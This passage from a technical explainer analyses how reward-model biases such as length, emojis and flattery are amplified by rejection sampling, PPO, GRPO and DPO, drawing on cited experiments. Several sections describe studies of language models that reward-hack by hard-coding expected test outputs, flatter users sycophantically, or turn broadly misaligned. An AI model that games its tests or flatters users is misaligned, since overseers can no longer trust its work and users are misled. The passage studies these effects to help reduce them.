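3. Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
4. Train the policy on the kept answers with cross-entropy, the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning.

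The next round starts from the updated policy.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, called this loop "reward ranked fine-tuning". They used 2,048 prompts per round, with $k$ between 8 and 32. ReST (reinforced self-training), from the same year, alternates between growing a dataset with the policy's own samples and improving the policy on that dataset, as described in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) brought the method to a widely used chat model. Meta trained five successive versions, using rejection sampling alone until the fourth and then adding PPO. The training of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 has since included rejection sampling.

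### What the policy learns from the kept answers

Let $\pi_k$ be the best-of-$k$ distribution. The cross-entropy loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(\pi_k),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training and $H(\pi_k)$, the entropy of the best-of-$k$ distribution, does not depend on it. The loss is therefore lowest when the policy matches best-of-$k$ exactly. With perfect imitation, one round transmits as much of each bias as best-of-$k$ sampling does.

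The loss covers every token of a kept answer, including tokens that didn't contribute to its score. Suppose an answer is kept because it alone gets a calculation right, and it also opens by complimenting the user's question. Training then makes both the calculation and the compliment more probable. Over many prompts, features unrelated to the score don't become more common overall, because kept answers contain them about as often as discarded ones do. Features that correlate with the score do become more common, as they do under best-of-n.

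Unrelated features can still drift by chance. If 10% of answers have such a feature, its share among 2,048 kept answers has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and the next round starts from whatever share the policy learned. A feature found in 0.1% of answers has a 13% chance of being absent from the kept set. Something like this may have happened to Llama 2. Its third version, trained only on samples from the second, was worse at composing rhyming lines than earlier versions. Meta then added the best samples from all previous rounds to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

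Unlike DPO, rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves rejected answers out of the loss, so the policy gets no information about what was wrong with them. The selected answer's weight also doesn't depend on how far it outscored the others. If all $k$ answers to a prompt flatter the user, the highest-scoring one enters the training set with the same weight as an excellent answer to another prompt. When 80% of a policy's answers are flattering, this happens on 41% of prompts at $k=4$.

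### Repeated rounds multiply the selection

Repetition makes the method much stronger than a single round suggests. Let $U$ again be an answer's reward quantile under the base policy. After one round of perfect imitation, the probability that an answer's quantile is at most $u$ is $u^k$, since all $k$ draws must fall at or below $u$. The second round draws $k$ answers from this new distribution, which gives $(u^k)^k = u^{k^2}$. After $m$ rounds with the same reward model,

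$$\Pr(U \le u) = u^{k^m}.$$

This is exactly the distribution that best-of-$k^m$ sampling produces from the base policy. Two rounds of best-of-4 match best-of-16, and five rounds match best-of-1,024. The table applies this to the emoji example, where the rate starts at 10%. The last column shows the best-of-n ceiling for a feature that starts at 0.1%.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent $n$ | KL divergence from base policy (nats) | Emoji rate | Ceiling for a 0.1% feature |
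|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 34% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 48% | 6% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 60% | 23% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 71% | 64% |

The KL figures are upper bounds, as Beirami and colleagues showed for best-of-n in general. Each of the five rounds moves the policy 0.64 nats from the previous one, which adds up to 3.2 nats, but the final policy is 5.9 nats from the base. A developer who checks only the distance between successive versions will therefore underestimate how far the policy has moved from the base.

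Five rounds of best-of-4 need 20 samples per prompt, while best-of-1,024 needs 1,024. This helps explain why *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found it "far more sample-efficient" to draw each round's answers from the updated policy than to keep sampling from the starting one. Repeated rounds also weaken the protection that best-of-$n$ offers against rare habits. Best-of-$n$ can make an answer at most $n$ times as probable, a bound that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its analysis. With $m$ rounds of best-of-$k$, the limit rises from $k$ to $k^m$. It rises again if the developer also uses best-of-$n$ sampling after training, so two rounds of best-of-4 followed by best-of-4 sampling amount to best-of-64.

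*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) bases a training algorithm on this composition rule. In its summarization experiments, training toward a fixed best-of-$n$ target soon stopped raising the reward, while repeated rounds with $n=2$ or $n=4$ kept raising it. Both approaches gave essentially the same reward at a given KL divergence. Running more rounds thus acts like raising $n$, and a developer who runs too many can overoptimize even with a small $k$.

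However, compounding across rounds depends on the selection rule. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST for math and programming problems and uses a binary reward for correctness. If training keeps all the right answers and the policy imitates them perfectly, the first round removes every wrong answer, so a second round has none left to filter out.

### Why real training falls short of the rule

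In practice the policy imitates the kept answers imperfectly. Dong and colleagues' starting policy had an average reward of 0.77, and best-of-8 sampling from it gave 2.48. Training with $k=8$ took about 15 to 18 rounds to converge. With perfect imitation, 15 rounds would match best-of-35-trillion sampling from the starting policy, but the trained policy reached only 2.14, less than best-of-8 sampling gave. With $k=32$, the trained policy reached 2.29, compared with 3.43 for best-of-32 sampling from the starting policy.

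The loss may account for some of the shortfall. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes a policy for giving a kept answer too little probability, but penalizes it less for spreading probability over mediocre answers. Sessa and colleagues compared this loss with one that also penalizes the policy for producing answers that best-of-8 would rarely return. The combined loss raised the policy's reward quantiles significantly more. The policy can also generalize poorly, as in one of Dong and colleagues' runs, where the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

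Dong and colleagues sampled a new batch of prompts each round, so the second round could build on the first only where the policy had learned something that applied to the new prompts. A habit such as ending with an emoji applies to almost any prompt, but the correct answer to one question rarely helps with another. Biases of style may therefore compound over more rounds than improvements in content. This is a prediction based on how the method works. Average rewards can't be used to test it because they combine the effects of style and content.

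The reward model may also change between rounds. Meta collected new human comparisons as it trained *Llama 2* and scored each round's samples with the best reward model then available. A bias that every version shares will still compound, but a corrected reward model can partly reverse the effect of earlier rounds. In the emoji example, if the second round's reward model scores only quality, the share of answers with emojis falls back from 20% to about 12%, because many of those answers won the first round thanks to their bonus and are worse than their competitors. Meta saw no divergence between its reward models' scores and those of a more general reward model, and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it.

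Selected answers can also train a different model from the one that generated them. Meta ran rejection sampling only on its largest model, which had 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned its smaller models on the results. The best-of-n ceiling on a habit's frequency then depends on how common the habit is in the large model's answers, so a small model can learn habits that would almost never have appeared in its own samples.

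### Answer length after distillation

Two experiments tracked length while training policies to imitate best-of-n. One of them, in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), used dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and treated changes in length as undesirable. The method trains a policy on the best of eight answers and also contrasts the best answer with the worst. The resulting policy beat the base policy far more often than policies trained with other methods did for a similarly small change in length. Best-of-8 sampling itself also had little effect on length.

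Gui and colleagues also prove that best-of-n has almost the highest possible win rate for its KL divergence. At $n=8$, it beats the base policy in 8/9 of comparisons when judged by the score used for selection. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small change in length. By the covariance rule, best-of-8 would have changed length considerably if length had correlated strongly with the score, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the correlation was weak.

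The answer lengths in *RAFT* are harder to interpret. The trained policy's answers were 7% longer than the starting policy's with $k=32$ and less than 1% longer with $k=8$. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes answers less varied, they were 3% longer with $k=32$ and 8% longer with $k=8$. A simple length bias should have lengthened answers more as $k$ grew at both temperatures. PPO against the same reward model made answers 12% to 14% shorter, but Dong and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights with PPO and used a KL penalty, so the difference may not come from the algorithm alone.

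### One reward model can push traits in opposite directions

A reward model gives each answer a single score, but different traits covary differently with that score. Suppose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake outscores one that corrects it 60% of the time, while a program that cheats on its tests outscores one that doesn't only 40% of the time. If each bad behavior starts at 77%, best-of-2 raises the first by about 3.5 percentage points and lowers the second by the same amount. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a related result for selecting the top-scoring of any $k$ answers. If the share of misaligned answers never falls as the score rises, selection cannot make misalignment rarer, and neither can increasing $k$. If the share never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

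They also ran an experiment with an external reward model. First they fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways:

- **Sycophancy:** confirming a user's wrong answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem.
- **Reward hacking:** exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, for example by hard-coding the outputs that a test expects.
- **Emergent misalignment:** giving harmful answers on many subjects after training on risky financial advice.
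- **Spurious correlation:** rating a restaurant review as more positive because it mentions ambiance.

Africa and Mani then had each misbehaving model write several answers to each new prompt. A reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which Fein and colleagues also tested, picked the best answer to each prompt. Africa and Mani fine-tuned the misbehaving model on these answers and measured the behavior again. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five random seeds gave 20 runs per behavior. As a control, they trained the same four models on a single answer per prompt, with no selection.

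| Behavior | Runs in which it fell, with reward model | Average change (points) | Runs in which it fell, no selection | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | +1.5 | 30% | -0.7 |
| Reward hacking | 65% | -6.2 | 70% | -7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 75% | -0.5 | 80% | -0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.7 | 40% | +1.2 |

With the reward model, sycophancy fell in only two of 20 runs, which is very unlikely to be chance ($p=0.0004$). The evidence that the other behaviors changed is much weaker. Reward hacking fell in 13 runs, which is compatible with chance ($p=0.26$), and the result for emergent misalignment ($p=0.04$) is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

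The control also suggests that the reward model did not cause these two declines, since both behaviors fell at least as much without it. Training on the model's own answers seems to be enough to weaken them. Only sycophancy changed direction on average, falling slightly in the control and rising slightly with selection. The gap of about two points is only a rough estimate of what selection added, because the control always took the most probable next token, while rejection sampling needs varied answers to choose from.

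The starting policy made a larger difference than this gap. The experiment also used five other ways of producing the training answers, most of which relied on the model's own judgments or probabilities. Across these five, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points when the experiment started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and fell by an average of 0.2 points when it started with the instruction-tuned version.

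## PPO and other on-policy reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning often collects thousands of answers before it changes the policy. PPO changes the policy after every batch, so the next batch comes from a slightly different model. A run can take hundreds of these small steps, and a habit that becomes slightly more common with each step can end up in nearly every answer.

### One PPO update

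The policy at the start of the update, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then subtracts a KL penalty from each score:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty subtracts $2.3\beta$ from the reward of an answer that is now ten times as probable as under the base policy, and adds to the reward of an answer that has become less probable. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base policy.

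The *advantage* of an answer is $A(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the average reward the current policy earns on that prompt. A second network, trained alongside the policy, usually estimates $V$. In the emoji example, the 10% of answers with an emoji get a one-point bonus, so at the start of training their average advantage is +0.9 and that of the other answers is −0.1.

PPO then adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Let $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since the start of the update. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, write the objective as

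$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big],$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, PPO gains nothing by making a good answer more than 20% more probable, or a bad one more than 20% less probable. This discourages large jumps based on one batch, but it doesn't limit the total change. At 20% per update, an answer becomes 1,000 times as probable in 38 updates. Many implementations clip the probability of each token instead, so a long answer's probability can change by much more than 20% at once.

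The KL penalty sets an end point for training. At the KL-regularized optimum, $\ln(\pi_\beta/\pi_0) = r/\beta - \ln Z$, so the penalized reward is $\beta \ln Z$ for every answer to the prompt. All advantages are then zero, so the policy stops changing.

### GRPO's comparison within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in the training of reasoning models, does without the second network. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average score, in standard deviations:

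$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The clipping is the same as in PPO. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the KL penalty is a separate term in the objective and doesn't enter the advantage.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small bias. Suppose that eight answers are equally good, two of them end with an emoji, and the reward model gives those two an extra 0.01 points. Their advantages are +1.73 and the others' are −0.58, the same as if the bonus were a full point. If the answers differ widely in quality, the extra 0.01 points barely affect the advantages. GRPO should therefore pass on slight biases mostly through prompts on which the policy's answers are about equally good.

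### How the loop amplifies a habit

An idealized update shows how the steps add up. Let each update multiply every answer's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. $V(x)$ is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels. Without a KL penalty, the policy after $m$ updates is

$$\pi_m(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\eta m\, r(x,y)}}{Z_m}.$$

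This is the KL-regularized optimum with $\beta = 1/(\eta m)$, so every further update has the same effect as a lower $\beta$. For small $\eta$, one update changes the bias rate $p_m$ by about

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_m}(g, r) = \eta\,p_m(1-p_m)(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0).$$

This is the weak-optimization form of Shapira and colleagues' covariance rule, but it uses the current policy instead of the base policy, so the covariance grows as a rare habit becomes more common. The table shows two habits that each earn a one-point bonus, assuming that $\eta = 0.1$ and the rest of the reward is independent of the habit.

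| Updates | Habit that starts at 10% | Habit that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 86% | 5% |
| 80 | 99.7% | 75% |
| 120 | 99.99% | 99.4% |

Best-of-16 could never raise the rarer habit above 1.6%. In on-policy training it stays rare for a long time and then spreads quickly.

In practice, a PPO update can only reward answers that the policy has sampled. If a habit appears in 0.1% of answers, a batch of 512 has a 40% chance of including it, and ten such batches have a 99% chance. Best-of-n has to sample the habit again among the $n$ answers it draws for each user. PPO can reinforce a habit sampled on one training prompt and make it more probable on others, if the policy generalizes from the first prompt, as it probably does with habits of style.

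A judge's bias can pass to the policy even when it makes up a small part of the reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on scores from judges with a preference between two animals, such as sloths and lemurs, on tasks built around numbers or syllables. The researchers split each score into a part shared by two judges with opposite preferences and a part on which the judges differed, which made up a few percent of the reward's variance. Removing the second part eliminated the transfer of the preference to the policy in two settings, although the policy still moved as far from its starting point as before. The effects were modest, and another result in the paper depended on the exact wording of the judge's preference.

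### Habits that the reward doesn't mention

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained small language models from scratch on math solutions in several formats, then ran PPO with a reward only for correct final answers. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the format of the OpenMathInstruct1 dataset and 28% in the format of the TinyGSM dataset. Within one pass over the training problems, it switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format. In a model trained only on TinyGSM before PPO, PPO also made smaller conventions more uniform, such as which quotation marks to use around comments in code.

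In most runs, PPO settled on the format that was most accurate at the start, as the covariance rule would predict. But when the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, PPO settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format and overall accuracy fell, even though TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start. Real training can therefore depart from the idealized update and spread a format that initially earned less reward.

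Chance in the sampling is one way to lose an alternative. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, consider a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability $\mu$, and a rare type of correct answer with probability $\tau$. A group of $N$ answers contains both correct and incorrect answers, but none of the rare type, with probability

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

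If half the answers are correct, and 1% are correct and in plain prose, then 49% of groups of two, 92% of groups of eight and 8% of groups of 256 contain both correct and incorrect answers but no correct answer in plain prose. In these groups, GRPO raises the probability of the correct answers it sampled, and correct answers in plain prose can lose probability even though they would have earned full reward. They lose less with groups of two because both answers often get the same reward, which produces no update.

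Clipping may also favor tokens that are already likely. If the upper clip is set at a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further reinforcement above 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) traces the debate over this "upper-clipping bias" to experiments with random rewards. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). It is still unclear why. Clipping may have amplified the model's habit of reasoning in code, the model may have already seen the test questions, or strong models may improve for other reasons, with the clipping effect too small to matter.

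### The starting probability

The idealized update can amplify any habit with a probability above zero, but in practice a habit can be so rare that the model never produces it during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by giving zero reward unless an answer contained an exact film quote about life and a box of chocolates. Some models started reinforcement learning unmodified, while others first had supervised training that made them more likely to produce the quote.

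| Model | Quote rate before | Quote rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, supervised first | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, supervised first | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, supervised first | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised first | 42.8% | 100% |

The unmodified Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quote quickly, much like the rare habit in the idealized example. There is no universal starting success rate above which this happens, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with a success rate of 3.9% on a competition math problem, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate for the quote, but reached only 10.2%.

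When a judge model gave partial credit for each correct step of the math problem, the success rate rose from 3.9% to 92.2%. When the reward for the quote depended on how closely the answer resembled it, Qwen3-1.7B had a success rate of 48.8% instead of 10.0%, but Qwen3-8B still never produced the quote.

Reward models often give partial credit for biased features. If a reward model favors length, a 220-word answer scores a little higher than a 200-word one, and training can gradually lengthen answers to 1,000 words even if the initial policy never sampled one that long. A preference for one exact phrase is closer to all-or-nothing. If no answer in the batch contains the phrase, the preference has no effect on the update.

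A larger sample doesn't always help. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a policy had to press three colored buttons in the right order. When that order was green-blue-red, which the policy already chose 60% of the time, GRPO raised its success rate to 100% within eight updates. When the order was red-red-green, even groups of 256 samples contained no success, and the policy learned nothing. The starting model also affects which reward flaws the policy can exploit. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

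A feature that appears in every answer is just as hard to change. It adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out of the advantage. Even a penalty can't remove it until the policy samples an answer without it. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt is at most proportional to $s^{2/3}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers. The gradient therefore approaches zero as the scores become equal, even if all the answers are bad. Their theorem covers PPO at the start of each update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can offset this effect when the scores differ slightly, but not when they are identical.

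In 2023 Razin and colleagues found that three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark had many prompts for which rewards were low and barely varied. A short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

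Supervised training therefore partly determines which habits a model already has when reinforcement learning begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. The supervised stage generally added the most, especially in how readily the models validated users' feelings or behavior. Reinforcement learning can still raise or lower sycophancy after that. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared 40 GRPO runs, half emphasizing particular values and half suppressing them. After 1,000 steps, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasized values were more sycophantic than a neutral baseline, and all 20 that suppressed them were less so. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance.

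### How much of PPO's gain was length

The best-known early measurement of length bias under PPO is in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They trained first-generation Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogues (RLCD). They sorted the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band, so that longer answers could not account for any gain.

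| Task | Average length before PPO (tokens) | After PPO | Share of reward gain within length bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before PPO were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15.1%. Answers on Stack were already close to the maximum length, so PPO could gain less by making them longer.

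Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for PPO with the reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges were language models, which may have preferred longer answers, but length alone doesn't explain the wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length evidently changed the content too, perhaps by making it more detailed.

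Training with newer reward models can still make answers longer. Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, the model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The extra length wasn't necessary for the higher score, since training with a reward rescaled for length reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens.

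This is consistent with Fein and colleagues' math test, where the reward model tended to give padded answers lower scores, because the longer answers a policy samples may also be more thorough. With the same reward model and a different policy, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty made answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

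Answers can grow longer even when the reward depends only on correctness. *Cliff* (2026) shows that if every token of an answer gets the same advantage, GRPO encourages longer answers exactly when the correct answers in a group are longer on average than the incorrect ones. GRPO's loss can add its own effect on length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this effect to averaging over the tokens of each answer, which gives each token more weight in a short answer than in a long one. Training therefore favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones. The two effects roughly balance in a single GRPO step.

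### Goblins across model generations

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is an example of this loop in a deployed model. OpenAI's figures imply that the average answer with the Nerdy personality mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as the average answer without it. The reward applied only to the Nerdy setting, but mentions grew by a similar proportion with and without that personality, as one would expect if training raised the word's log-odds by a similar amount everywhere.

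The habit outlasted the reward that had encouraged it, which fits OpenAI's view that supervised training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had this personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its supervised data contained many answers with these words. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, but most uses of the word "frog" were legitimate.

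OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it also added an instruction not to mention creatures. OpenAI did not publish the share of answers that mentioned goblins at each stage, so its account supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much of the increase came from reinforcement learning.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied why some habits spread beyond the system prompt used in training and others don't. They trained 120 models on four behaviors, including goblin mentions and sycophancy, under 15 system prompts. The further the training prompt put the model's internal state from its default, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

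An intervention supports the same conclusion. The researchers first trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt. The gap in sycophancy between that prompt and others shrank from 26.0 to 5.6 points, but the gap for goblins shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3. These models learned their habits through supervised training, so the results show how a habit spreads between prompts, not how reinforcement learning produces it. In a separate reinforcement-learning experiment, a KL penalty that preserved a reference persona cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

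## Direct preference optimization on reward-model-labeled pairs

Unlike PPO, DPO needs the reward model's scores only once, to build a dataset of pairs. It then trains the policy on the pairs with a loss much like the one that trains reward models. A reward-model bias can reach the policy only through these pairs, so how developers construct them affects how much of the bias the policy learns.

### Deriving the loss

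PPO with a KL penalty aims at the KL-regularized optimum, $\pi_\beta = \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Computing $Z$ directly would mean summing over every possible answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt. The term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi_\beta$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizing the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

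$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)\big)$ is the *implicit reward*. DPO fits it to the pairs just as ordinary training fits a reward model's scores to comparisons, so a pattern in the labels becomes a bonus in the implicit reward. In the training set that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, a reward model that could detect only lists would give them a bonus of 0.64 points. DPO would produce the same bonus in the implicit reward if the policy could change only its use of lists. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that bonus multiplies the odds of a list by about 600.

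The gradient of the loss shows what each pair contributes:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the base policy, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. A pair's weight falls toward zero as the implicit reward of the chosen answer rises above that of the rejected one. The last bracket is a difference, so anything the two answers share tends to cancel. If both open with the same compliment to the user, the compliment drops out of the gradient entirely, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning would train the policy to repeat it.

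### Pairing the best answer with the worst

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual way of building the dataset:

1. Sample $n$ answers to each prompt from the policy, often five.
2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Take the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.
4. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) applies this recipe with four answers per prompt and a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge. It keeps helpfulness pairs only if the better answer scores above 6 and leads by at least 2 points. To limit length bias, it also drops pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

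Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one makes a bias more visible in the data. The table shows what happens in the emoji example (10% starting rate, one-point bonus) when the higher-scoring answer always becomes the chosen one.

| Answers in the pair | Chosen answers with an emoji | Rejected answers with an emoji | Pairs in which only one answer has an emoji | Share of those in which it is the chosen one |
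|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 14.7% | 5.3% | 18% | 76% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 22.4% | 2.7% | 24% | 91% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 33.7% | 1.4% | 34% | 97% |

DPO gives all pairs the same weight at the start of training, so its initial push toward emojis is proportional to the gap in emoji use between chosen and rejected answers. That gap is 9 points for random pairs, 20 for the best and worst of five answers, and 32 for the best and worst of sixteen.

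The choice of pairs also changes the policy that DPO converges to. Suppose the policy could change only how often it uses emojis. DPO's loss would then be lowest when the implicit bonus for an emoji equals the log-odds that the answer with the emoji was chosen. If the pairs are the best and worst of five answers, that bonus is about 2.4 points, although the reward model's bonus is only 1. At $\beta = 1$, the KL-regularized optimum uses emojis in 23% of answers. DPO would reach 26% with random pairs, 54% with the best and worst of five, and about 80% with the best and worst of sixteen.

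If the policy could also detect quality, DPO would reinforce quality to some extent, but it would probably still reinforce emojis, since they are easier to detect. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that, for a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, DPO can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the winner in the training data, even if the preference doesn't depend on it.

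*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measured features of both the preference pairs and the resulting policies' answers. For each of about 60,000 prompts, three reward models each picked the best and worst of five answers. The researchers then trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with DPO on each reward model's pairs and counted the features in its answers to MT-Bench, a small chat benchmark. The percentages exclude pairs whose answers had equal amounts of the feature.

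| Reward model | Chosen answer is longer | Average length after DPO (characters) | Chosen answer has more bold | Bold markers per answer after DPO | Chosen answer has more exclamation marks | Exclamation marks per answer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | 1,323 | – | 14.8 | – | 0.42 |
| GRM, 2B parameters | 54.9% | 1,538 | 65.3% | 21.2 | 67.6% | 0.50 |
| FsfairX, 7B | 63.2% | 1,612 | 67.1% | 18.6 | 52.0% | 0.24 |
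| INF, 70B | 50.8% | 1,669 | 66.8% | 19.8 | 65.0% | 0.39 |

How often a feature wins in the labeled pairs only roughly predicts how DPO will change its use. All three reward models chose the answer with more bold text about two-thirds of the time, and, as expected, the policies used 26% to 43% more of it after DPO. The INF model chose the longer answer in barely half of the pairs, yet its policy's answers grew the most, by 26%. The length gap may have been larger in pairs where the longer answer won, which a count of wins would miss. DPO could also have made answers more thorough, and therefore longer. INF's pairs favored exclamation marks too, but the policy used slightly fewer of them.

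### What the labels leave out

Because the labels do not record the size of the score gap, DPO initially gives a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 points the same weight as a pair whose scores differ by five. A 0.01-point difference would have little effect in PPO. Requiring a minimum score gap, as was done for LLM-jp-4, removes these close pairs.

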